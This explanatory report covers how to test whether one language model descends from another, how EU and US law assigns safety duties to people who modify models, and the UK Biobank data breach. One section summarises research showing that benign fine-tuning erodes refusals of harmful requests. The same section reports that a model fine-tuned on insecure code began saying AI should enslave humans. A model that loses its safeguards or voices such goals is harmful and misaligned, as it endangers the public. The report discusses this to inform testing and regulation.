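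Other weight tests are almost as accurate on known cases. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the numbers that two models use to represent the same tokens, and their method made no errors on a public benchmark. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares four weight-based methods on known fine-tunes of Qwen models, and all four gave every pair a similarity of at least 0.996 out of 1. Start-up C would find it very hard to deny its model's ancestry if the university could examine the weights.

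### Comparing outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for someone who can only send prompts and read the answers. The tester sends the same random fragments of text to the suspect model, the candidate parent and a set of control models, and records the next token from each. Fragments such as "To be or not to" are not useful, because almost any model would continue them with "be".

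The statistic is the share of prompts on which two models choose the same token. Suppose C's model agrees with A on 1,800 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,500. The gap of 10 percentage points is nearly eight times its standard error, so chance does not plausibly explain it. A gap of 2 points would be about one and a half standard errors and would fail the test. The candidate must beat every control, and the tester uses stricter thresholds to account for multiple comparisons.

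Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, over 600 in all. One collection had models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 531 smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parent-child pairs the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of all real pairs (its recall). In most cases the test had to pick the right parent from a list. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

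On the smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to flag models that were similar for reasons other than shared ancestry. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed was more useful, making 500 prompts about as effective as 3,000.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of larger models and below 10% in the more varied collection of smaller ones. Two medical models may agree only because both learned medical language, so the university should include other medical models among the controls when it tests C's hospital tool. An undisclosed descendant of A among the controls would cause the opposite error by making similarity inherited from A look ordinary.

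Output tests can also be badly wrong after heavy retraining. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from their output probabilities for a single token. By this measure, a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron that descends from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. The same study found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model when accessed through an interface. The study makes no claim about intent and allows for innocent explanations.

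### Planting a mark

The university could train secret responses into A before releasing it, such as particular one-word answers to 20 nonsense questions. If an unmarked model had a 1% chance of guessing each answer, it would get five or more right less than once in 500,000 attempts. The university would need to prove that it chose the questions in advance, perhaps by giving the biobank a hash of the list before release.

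Planting a mark takes extra training and can make a model slightly worse. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that ordinary fine-tuning can damage such marks. The university also can't add a mark to copies of A that people have already downloaded.

Another kind of mark goes into the text a model writes. The software slightly favours certain words in a secret pattern, which someone with the key can detect. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on such text picks up traces of the pattern, even when only 5% of its training text is watermarked. This is one of the few promising ways to detect distillation. But the company that made S ran M on its own computers and had no reason to turn on a watermark.

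Deliberate disguise makes all these tests less likely to detect a descendant.

### Several ancestors, merges and family trees

A test that names only the most likely parent is poorly suited to M, which has two parents and a grandparent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that produces a list of ancestors instead. Its null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally distant from the suspect. If the closest candidate stands out more than chance can explain, the tester adds it to the list and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out.

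Qiu and colleagues' test produces a list of a model's likely ancestors. Given enough prompts and certain statistical assumptions, the list will contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. They built their benchmark from 455 models. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average. They used 100,000 prompts per test by default, far more than Nikolić and colleagues needed.

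The guarantee protects against missing an ancestor, but it does not protect an innocent developer from a false accusation, since a list of all 50 candidates would satisfy it. The short lists in the experiments are reassuring, but a candidate can also stand out because it is a sibling of the suspect model or was trained on similar text.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first-round p-value as a "non-infringement score". The score averaged above 0.85 when none of the candidates was an ancestor and was close to zero when at least one was. A developer could reasonably cite a high score in response to an accusation, but a high score shows only that none of the listed candidates stood out.

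Bin Adil and Aamir's weight-comparison tool can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. It finds the combination of candidate parents that best reproduces a sample of the merged weights. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The estimates depend on having the right candidates, however. When they left a model's true parent off the list, the tool attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent.

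A similarity score also can't show which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Witness Overlap* by adding a third related model, which they call a witness. Suppose A has two fine-tuned children that changed by the same amount in unrelated directions. The three models form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at A, so the directions from A to its children have a cosine similarity of 0. From either child, the directions to A and to the other child have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, because the direction to the other child also points partly towards A. The parent is therefore the model with the lower cosine similarity.

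Li and colleagues tested this method on 176 models from 16 families. It identified the parent in 95.3% of pairs with one witness and in over 99% with every available witness. The signal weakens when the witness has changed much more than the child, so B would be a poor witness for the link between A and C. Another light fine-tune of A would be better. Telling parents from siblings is harder, with a balanced accuracy of only about 82%. The method also works on merges of two relatives, but Li and colleagues make no claim about merges across families, such as M.

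Reconstructing a whole family tree without the models' weights is harder still. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and that its descendants inherit part of this increase. If one model shows this increase on maths problems and another shows it on both maths and translation, the second is probably a descendant of the first.

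On 25 small family trees of models, the researchers' main method found the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples. With similar examples that the models had not seen, this fell to 56%, only slightly better than the 51% they got by comparing the models' outputs. The researchers also assumed that they knew the original base model, every model in the tree and every task used for fine-tuning. An outside investigator would rarely know all that, and the method does not cover models made by merging others.

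### Results to expect for B, C, M and S

| Model | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs | A mark planted in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Should work, because Zhu and colleagues detected descent after almost as much further training | Uncertain, because so much training may have changed its answers | May not survive |
| C | Should work very well | Should usually work | Has a better chance of surviving than in B |
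| M | Should work if the tester has C's weights or A's | Uncertain, because the other parent also affects its answers | May be too weak to detect |
| S | Cannot work | Can show a resemblance to M but not its cause | Unlikely to pass through M's text |

The prediction for M's weights follows from geometry. If M is an equal mix of C and an unrelated model with weights of similar overall size, its cosine similarity to C should be about 0.71. If C contributed only a tenth, the score would be about 0.11, still well above the 0.003 that Bin Adil and Aamir found for an unrelated pair.

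S is the hardest case because distillation leaves no link between the weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so their test would find S independent of M even if the company admitted using M. Nobody outside the company has S's weights to test anyway.

An output test could show that S resembles M more than it resembles other models. But Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. The university would need control models that had learned from similar text but not from M's, and it may not find any. Training files and download logs would be much better evidence. If they showed that the company used M, the university could compare weights to establish that M descends from A.

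### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations when real descent is rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pairs, each made up of a model and a possible parent, and 100 of them are real. The test has a recall of 85% and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs:

Correct accusations: 0.85 × 100 = 85

False accusations: 0.01 × 9,900 = 99

More than half of the 184 accusations are false. The precision Nikolić and colleagues reported would not hold in such a search, because real descent was common in their collections. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of the 531 were derived from others.

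For 95% of accusations to be correct in this example, the platform could make only about four false ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.045%. That may be achievable. When Li and colleagues reran Nikolić's test on their own models, it correctly flagged 146 of 160 real pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. But one error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could easily be five times higher, which would mean about 20 false accusations in the example.

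Other tests are much less suitable for a broad search. *One Token Is Enough* reports an error rate of 7.3% at the setting where the false-alarm and missed-match rates are equal. Across its trials of 165 genuine matches and 27,060 impostors, the test would accept about 153 genuine matches and 1,975 impostors at that setting.

A second test can remove most of the false accusations. Running a weight test with the same error rates on the 184 flagged pairs would flag about 72 related pairs and one unrelated pair. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is reasonable because training on similar text can cause false positives in an output test but shouldn't in a test of random starting weights.

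A positive result also makes descent more likely when there was already reason to suspect it. In the platform's search, a positive result makes descent about 46% likely. If earlier evidence, such as the internal name that revealed Composer 2's base, had already made descent 50% likely, the same result would raise that to about 99%.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleges that Huawei expanded the Qwen model and trained it further, a process known as upcycling, and that it fabricated parts of its technical report.

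The test measures how widely the weights vary within each layer. It calculates the standard deviation of four types of weight in every layer, adjusts for differences in scale, and compares the resulting curves between models. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Known fine-tunes kept almost the same curves as their parents, and so did a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled.

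Huawei denied the accusation the next day. It said it had developed Pangu itself and had not started from anyone else's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused, according to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (2025). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights.

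Some commenters on Chinese developer forums reasonably argued that standard deviations were not enough to establish similarity. Each curve has only one value per layer, and smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. The comparison covered twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. The accusers did not show how similar two independent models would be if their developers had used similar designs and training methods.

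The method is better than its critics suggested. On Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, the same statistic detected 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. This result makes the accusation worth investigating, but a benchmark cannot settle a single disputed case.

The accusers' analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that an archived copy was still available. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. Because Huawei had published the weights, a neutral laboratory could have applied several tests and reported how often each wrongly links independent models. Without such a study, the evidence justified asking Huawei for its training records but not declaring that it had copied Qwen.

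### How much proof is enough

One positive output test, a suspicious file name or a tip from an employee should be enough for the university to open an inquiry and ask a developer which model it started from. The university should make the request privately, because even an unproven accusation can damage a small company. A developer with a signed record and training logs can answer quickly.

Removing a model from a platform can harm both its maker and the people who rely on it, so a platform should require much stronger evidence for removal. The platform already has the weights, so it should test them. A reasonable minimum is a weight test with a p-value below one in a million, reproduced by a second person, and a check of which model came first. If a platform tested 10,000 unrelated pairs at that threshold, it would expect 0.01 false accusations, provided the test's assumptions held.

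The platform should also hear from the publisher, who may have private permission to use the parent model. Some complaints will be false. Shang and colleagues describe how someone could submit a close relative of a model and claim to own its parent. While it investigates, the platform can mark the ancestry as disputed and leave the model online, unless the model poses an urgent danger.

A civil court in the United States or England normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A p-value of one in a million cannot be compared directly with that standard, because it is not the probability that the developer is innocent. The judge must also weigh how common real descent is among similar models, and any other evidence. American federal judges can exclude expert evidence they consider unreliable, and they look at whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An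 expert should therefore present results for known relatives and for independent models of similar design, and let the other side rerun the analysis.

Shang and colleagues suggest that an owner first test a suspect model through its interface, then seek its weights through legal channels. They put the burden of proof on the person making the claim. For C or M, the weights could be enough to prove ancestry, though the university would still have to show that someone broke an enforceable term. For S, the university would need a court order for the company's training files, because no test of S's answers could prove on its own that M had written the training text.

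## Assigning safety duties after a model is modified

The university tested model A before releasing it, but start-up C has since changed the model, and the results apply only to the original. Someone has to test the new version, document the change and take responsibility for any harm the new version causes. The university knows the most about A, while C knows how it changed A and what it plans to sell.

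### Harmless training can weaken safeguards

Developers usually give a chat model safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights, so it can weaken those refusals even if nobody intends it to.

Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They took a chat version of Llama 2, the same size as A, and fine-tuned it on the ordinary questions and answers that Stanford had used to make Alpaca. The model complied with 0.3% of 330 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 16.1% after it.

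*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on 100 harmless examples can severely reduce a model's safety, and notes that toxicity filters can miss these examples entirely. Some examples do far more damage than others. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests after training on one set of 100 harmless examples, compared with fewer than 20% after training on randomly chosen ones.

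Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this, and neither did a version trained on secure code. A company that trained a model on its own old software could cause a milder version of this effect, though few real collections of code are almost entirely insecure.

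The damage is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. C therefore has to test the exact weights it plans to release, and can't rely on results for A or for an earlier version of its own model.

Most of these figures come from older models, and researchers often chose data or questions that would show the problem clearly, so an ordinary fine-tune may do less harm. A may also have had little safety training to lose, since it is a research model. Weaker refusals probably matter little in C's hospital tool while staff can use it only to draft letters. They matter much more once C publishes the weights, because anyone, including the hobbyist, can then ask the model anything.

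### What a model's provider must do in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, normally whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. It has separate rules for models and systems, but the boundary between the two categories is unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found far more definitions of a system than of a model. They suggest a model consists of its trained weights and their arrangement, while a system adds other parts, including an interface. By these definitions, A, B, C's fine-tune, M and S are all models, and C's hospital tool is a system.

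The Act's model rules apply to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that some of its examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits, were not typical of the models it wanted to regulate. Training A took about 3×10^23 operations, so A is above the higher threshold too.

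According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider must give companies that build on its model a description of its intended tasks, acceptable uses, design, formats, and the type and origin of its training data, along with instructions for integrating it. The provider must also keep fuller technical records for regulators, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

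These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

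Providers of most free and open-source models do not have to prepare the documents for regulators and downstream companies. The university could not use this exemption for A because the Commission excludes licences limited to research or non-commercial use. The Commission also excludes licences that require separate commercial permission for particular uses, and the university needs such a requirement to respect the biobank's conditions. If the Act's research exemption covered the release, the university would not have these duties, but C would then have no legal right to the information.

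The rules also do not require the provider of a model like A to run safety tests. The provider must record how it tested the model and what it found, but only providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must look for dangerous capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, over 30 times as many as A used.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

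Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. It expects that much training to make a real difference and to involve a lot of new data.

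A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

B: 6 × 7 billion × 2.8 trillion ≈ 1.2×10^23 operations, or 40% of A's total

C: 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4×10^19 operations, or 0.014% of A's total

A third of A's total is about 1×10^23, so B passes and C falls far short.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3×10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3×10^24 for one with systemic risk. B can calculate A's total from A's published size and token count, so it would not need the fallback. For a base model above the relevant threshold, the fallback is always stricter than the real figure. A developer that keeps its computing figures secret can therefore create extra work for people who build on its model.

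B's duties would cover only what it changed. It would have to document its own training, apply a copyright policy to its 2.8 trillion tokens and publish a summary of them. Those tokens make up 29% of all the text used to train B's model. Anyone who wanted to know about the rest, including the biobank records, would need documents from the university.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used far more computing than the Commission's threshold. Cursor put the base at about a quarter of the total computing, so its own training took about three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would fall below the threshold only if about eight-ninths of its own computing did not count as training. It could still argue that a model good only at programming is not general-purpose.

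If that argument failed, Composer 2 might also count as a model with systemic risk. Moonshot says Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which suggests about 6×10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took more than 2×10^25 operations. Its provider would then have to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. This rough estimate relies on an approximate remark, so it only gives the AI Office a reason to ask Cursor for the figures.

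| Change | Computing used | Share of the original | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B continues training A | 1.2×10^23 operations | 40% | Yes |
| C fine-tunes A | 4×10^19 operations | 0.014% | No |
| Someone fine-tunes A on 100 short examples | About 10^16 operations | 0.000003% | No |
| The hobbyist merges two models to make M | About 10^10 operations, none of them training | Practically zero | No |
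| Cursor trains Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 | About three times the base | 300% | Yes |

S is not in the table because the company trained a new model instead of modifying M. The company is S's provider from the start, but it has the duties of a general-purpose model's provider only if S qualifies as a general-purpose model. S may not qualify, because training a small distilled model could easily take fewer than 10^23 operations.

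### Long chains and cheap changes

The test is practical for small developers because they can usually work out the result before they start modifying a model. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test's threshold, and that it might change its approach as people spend more on them. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the one-third figure unchanged because it appears only in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

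A chain of smaller modifications can avoid the test. Suppose five unconnected companies each take the previous company's model and add training worth 30% of A's original total. None of them passes a third, whether the regulator compares its work with A or with the model it started from. Yet together they have added one and a half times as much training as the university did. A single company that did all of it would have been a provider.

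It is also unclear who should document the changes in such a chain. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines make anyone clearly responsible for a modification below the threshold. This implies that the original provider is responsible, even if it had no part in the change. That makes little sense for an open model, since the university may never hear of C, let alone know what data C used.

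A company could also arrange its work to stay below the threshold. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and they expect firms to look for categories with lighter rules. They compare this with Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck and apply looser environmental rules. To stay below the threshold, a firm could split its training with an independent partner. Hiring the base model's developer to do the extra training would be less useful, because Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The original provider would then remain responsible for all of it.

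A more serious weakness is that the threshold misses changes that take little computing but make a model less safe. Fine-tuning A on 100 short examples takes about one ten-millionth of the computing set by the threshold, and the research on harmless data shows that this can be enough to undo much of a model's safety training. The Commission could ignore the indicator and ask whether the change was significant, but that might not help. A model that stops refusing dangerous requests has arguably gained no new capability or generality, and the third criterion, systemic risk, is meant for much larger models than A.

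The opposite error is less harmful. B might use 1.2×10^23 operations to train on more of the same kind of text and produce a model that behaves much like A. B would still have to write the documents, but its customers could use them.

### High-risk products and Article 25

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as tools that price health insurance or decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and have the system assessed before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

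Under Article 25 of the AI Act, responsibility for a high-risk system can move from one company to another. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the article as amended. Someone becomes the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one that remains high-risk, or give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so, regardless of how much computing they use. If a hospital adapted C's letter-writing tool to rank emergency patients, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it did no training.

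C would no longer be the provider of that version, but it would have to help the hospital. The amendment specifies that the first provider must hand over enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and how the system fails, and give access for testing. However, C has none of these duties if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its tool into a high-risk system. Most companies will probably add that statement to their terms, leaving customers like the hospital to do the testing with little help.

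Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under draft guidance the Commission published in May, a system advertised for general use counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out the high-risk uses. This gives the company selling S as a general chatbot another reason to exclude insurance pricing and patient ranking in its sales material and instructions. The exclusion at least tells customers what the company has not tested, although some will ignore it.

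Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, so C would need an agreement with the university before selling a high-risk product built on A. European law rarely requires a model's supplier and the company building on it to communicate. The requirement covers only those two parties, however, and the company selling S would probably have nobody to sign with because it trained S itself.

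A high-risk system on sale before the new dates is exempt from most of these rules until its provider significantly changes its design. The delay spares companies from reassessing old products all at once, but it also gives them a reason to put off major updates, including some that would make a product safer. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

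### Who answers for harm

Someone who does not count as a modified model's provider under the AI Act can still be liable for it. The Commission's guidelines expressly leave liability to other laws. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, can be liable as its manufacturer. C could therefore have to compensate an injured patient even though its fine-tuning used only 0.014% as much computing as A used. The hobbyist faces much less risk of liability, because the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

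A Chinese court also looked at the finished product in a criminal case about AlienChat, a chatbot app. According to Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and did not blame the underlying model, because other parts of the app had drawn out the behaviour. This approach seems right when an app's maker writes instructions that steer a model towards unlawful content, but it would be harder to justify if the model had a serious fault that its developer knew about and the app's maker could not have found.

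### Tests based on risk

Medical-device law offers a simple alternative to counting operations. In the United States, a company that alters a finished device becomes a remanufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties, if the work significantly changes the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Replacing a worn part with an identical one does not count, however long it takes, but a quick software change might. A regulator using this approach for models would ask how C's fine-tuning changed A, regardless of how many operations it took.

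Hacker and Holweg combine the two approaches in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025). They would keep a computing threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether the change creates or worsens a risk. Anyone whose modification met this combined test would become both the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer for liability purposes. They also propose joint testing of the original and modified models, a public database of modifications, and simpler procedures for small firms.

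Their test would catch the low-compute change that the Commission's indicator misses. It would be harder to apply, because C would have to judge the risks of its own product and has an interest in finding none. The review would work better if it started from measured results, such as how many harmful requests the model accepts before and after the change.

Some American states have laws that address model modification, though mostly for very large models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required the developer of a very large model to take precautions against severe harm from other people's fine-tuned copies. A modifier would have taken over that duty only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That amount of compute is 30% of what it takes to train a base model of 10^26 operations, close to the European threshold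 of one third, but only 3% for a base model ten times larger.

California's current law on the largest models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It would therefore cover the chain of five companies once their model's total passed that threshold. It is less clear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model becomes a frontier developer itself.

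Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model would itself count as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state's frontier-model law would affect anyone in the invented lineage, because A is more than 300 times too small.

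California's AB 2013 is more relevant to C. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with no computing threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a system counts as a developer if the change materially alters its functions or performance. But the law covers only systems for the public, which doesn't include a hospital's medical staff, so C's letter tool might fall outside it. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI law was closer to Hacker and Holweg's idea. It treated people as developers if they deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

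### Upstream or downstream?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three options for the EU and Britain. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. The paper recommends guidance for both groups and some duties for original developers. It recommends regulating modifiers directly only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

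There are good reasons to assign safety duties to the original developer first. A few large companies make the most powerful models, and they have the staff and money to test them. If they keep the weights on their own servers, they can also limit what customers do, for instance by checking each fine-tuned version before it is used. Under the Commission's guidelines, control of the weights can help determine whether the original developer or the customer made a modification.

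The university has none of these advantages after it releases A. It can't foresee every dataset people will use or stop them from using it. If it were responsible for everything others did with A, it would probably stop publishing models, and researchers would lose more than the public gained. Strict upstream duties could also lead commercial developers to forbid useful modifications along with dangerous ones.

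Downstream developers know what they changed and what they are selling. However, Williams and colleagues point out that these developers may not know enough about the original model to recognise a new risk, and that there are too many of them for one set of rules to suit them all. A law that treated hobbyists like hospital suppliers would be unfair, and hardly anyone would obey it.

Each safety test should go to the party that can run it most cheaply. Before releasing A, the university should test it for dangerous abilities and leaked records. It should also fine-tune A on several ordinary datasets and publish how far the safety results fall. Ten trial runs the size of C's would cost less than $600 in computing. C would still need to run its own tests, since small differences in training can change the result, but it could use the published results to decide what to look for.

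C should then run the university's safety tests on its finished model and publish the results beside those for A. Generating answers to 1,000 requests takes a few minutes on one chip, and another model can grade most of them. If A complied with 20 of the requests and C's model with 60, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and C should repair the model or warn people before releasing it. A rise from 20 to 25 could easily be due to chance. The university should keep some of its questions private so that nobody can train a model just to pass the tests.

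Regulators could compare a modified model with the original to decide when the modifier takes on more duties. A large fall in a safety score, a new high-risk purpose, or training that uses more than a third of the original model's compute should each be enough. When a model has been modified several times, the regulator should compare the latest version with the last one that was fully tested, so that small declines don't build up unnoticed.

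Developers could borrow another idea from medicine for changes they expect to make often. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a written plan of future changes and the tests that will accompany them. If C plans to retrain its hospital tool every month, it could agree on such a plan with the hospital once. It would then need a new review only when a test failed or the tool was given a new purpose.

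The hobbyist should have to do very little beyond naming M's parents and stating that nobody has tested the merge. The company selling S earns money from it and can test it before customers use it, so the company should bear the full safety duty for S, whatever M's page says. The company can test S without knowing its ancestry, but it would know better what to test for if somebody had passed on the university's warnings.

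## Responding to a breach, a withdrawal or a flaw found upstream

Years after releasing A, the university may learn that someone has leaked the records behind it, that it has lost permission to use them, or that the model has a dangerous fault. It would then have to reach the people who hold models derived from A, most of whom it has never dealt with. UK Biobank faced an easier version of this problem in 2026, because it had a signed contract with every institution that held its data.

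### The UK Biobank breach

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. According to UK Biobank's June oversight report (2026), most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download free. Three appeared to offer individual participants' records, without names, and one was advertised as covering all 500,000 people.

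Staff posed as a buyer to get screenshots from one seller, and a monitoring firm obtained a sample from another. They then compared the contents with UK Biobank's records of what it had supplied to each project. One listing led to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate had used a colleague's login, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done the same.

The screenshot in the remaining listing showed participant codes that UK Biobank had given to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset on offer matched a project led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody had explained the mismatch by June. This kind of tracing can identify which project received the data, but not who leaked it.

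UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Tongji, Chao-Yang and Chao-Yang's partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital. It also closed its research platform to everyone on 23 April at the British government's request. Alibaba removed the listings for the data with help from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it could not verify.

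Since 2024 UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to work on the platform, which stopped them from downloading the original files. They could still download their results, and the platform did not check whether a results file contained participants' records. UK Biobank thinks the people behind the listings altered the data and then exported it this way. A year earlier, medConfidential (2025) had quoted a letter from some of the platform's users warning that a malicious user could "trivially export data". UK Biobank was already planning an automated check. It had not introduced manual checks in the meantime because it estimated they would need more than 80 staff.

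### What the contract achieved

The contract made institutions responsible for what happened to the data, so UK Biobank could act against the hospitals even though the postgraduate and the temporary employee had never registered as researchers. It could also end the hospitals' other projects and demand that they delete everything they held.

The contract did not prevent the breach or help UK Biobank discover it. UK Biobank had relied largely on institutions to certify each year that they were following the rules, and its own monitoring missed the listings. It had also allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the 2024 change. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their contracts ended. Many may have deleted the data without replying, but UK Biobank can't tell which.

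UK Biobank had the right to audit deletion, and its Oversight Committee now wants it to use that right, concentrating on the riskiest cases. Audits would help, but they can't prove that every copy has gone. If about 40 of the 700 institutions still held data, it wouldn't be very surprising for inspections of 50 chosen at random to miss them all. Inspections could also miss copies that researchers keep elsewhere. In Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, a former UK Biobank researcher, pointed out that scientists sometimes post data on their own GitHub pages and leave it there when they change jobs. UK Biobank first found participants' data on a code-sharing site in 2022.

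Refusing further access is a stronger sanction than an audit. Lord Vallance, a minister, told the same debate that institutions would get no more access until they had proved deletion, and UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* makes compliance a condition of returning to the platform. This sanction should work on institutions that want to keep using the data, but it gives UK Biobank little power over one that has finished its research. The university has even less power over someone who already has A and needs nothing more from it.

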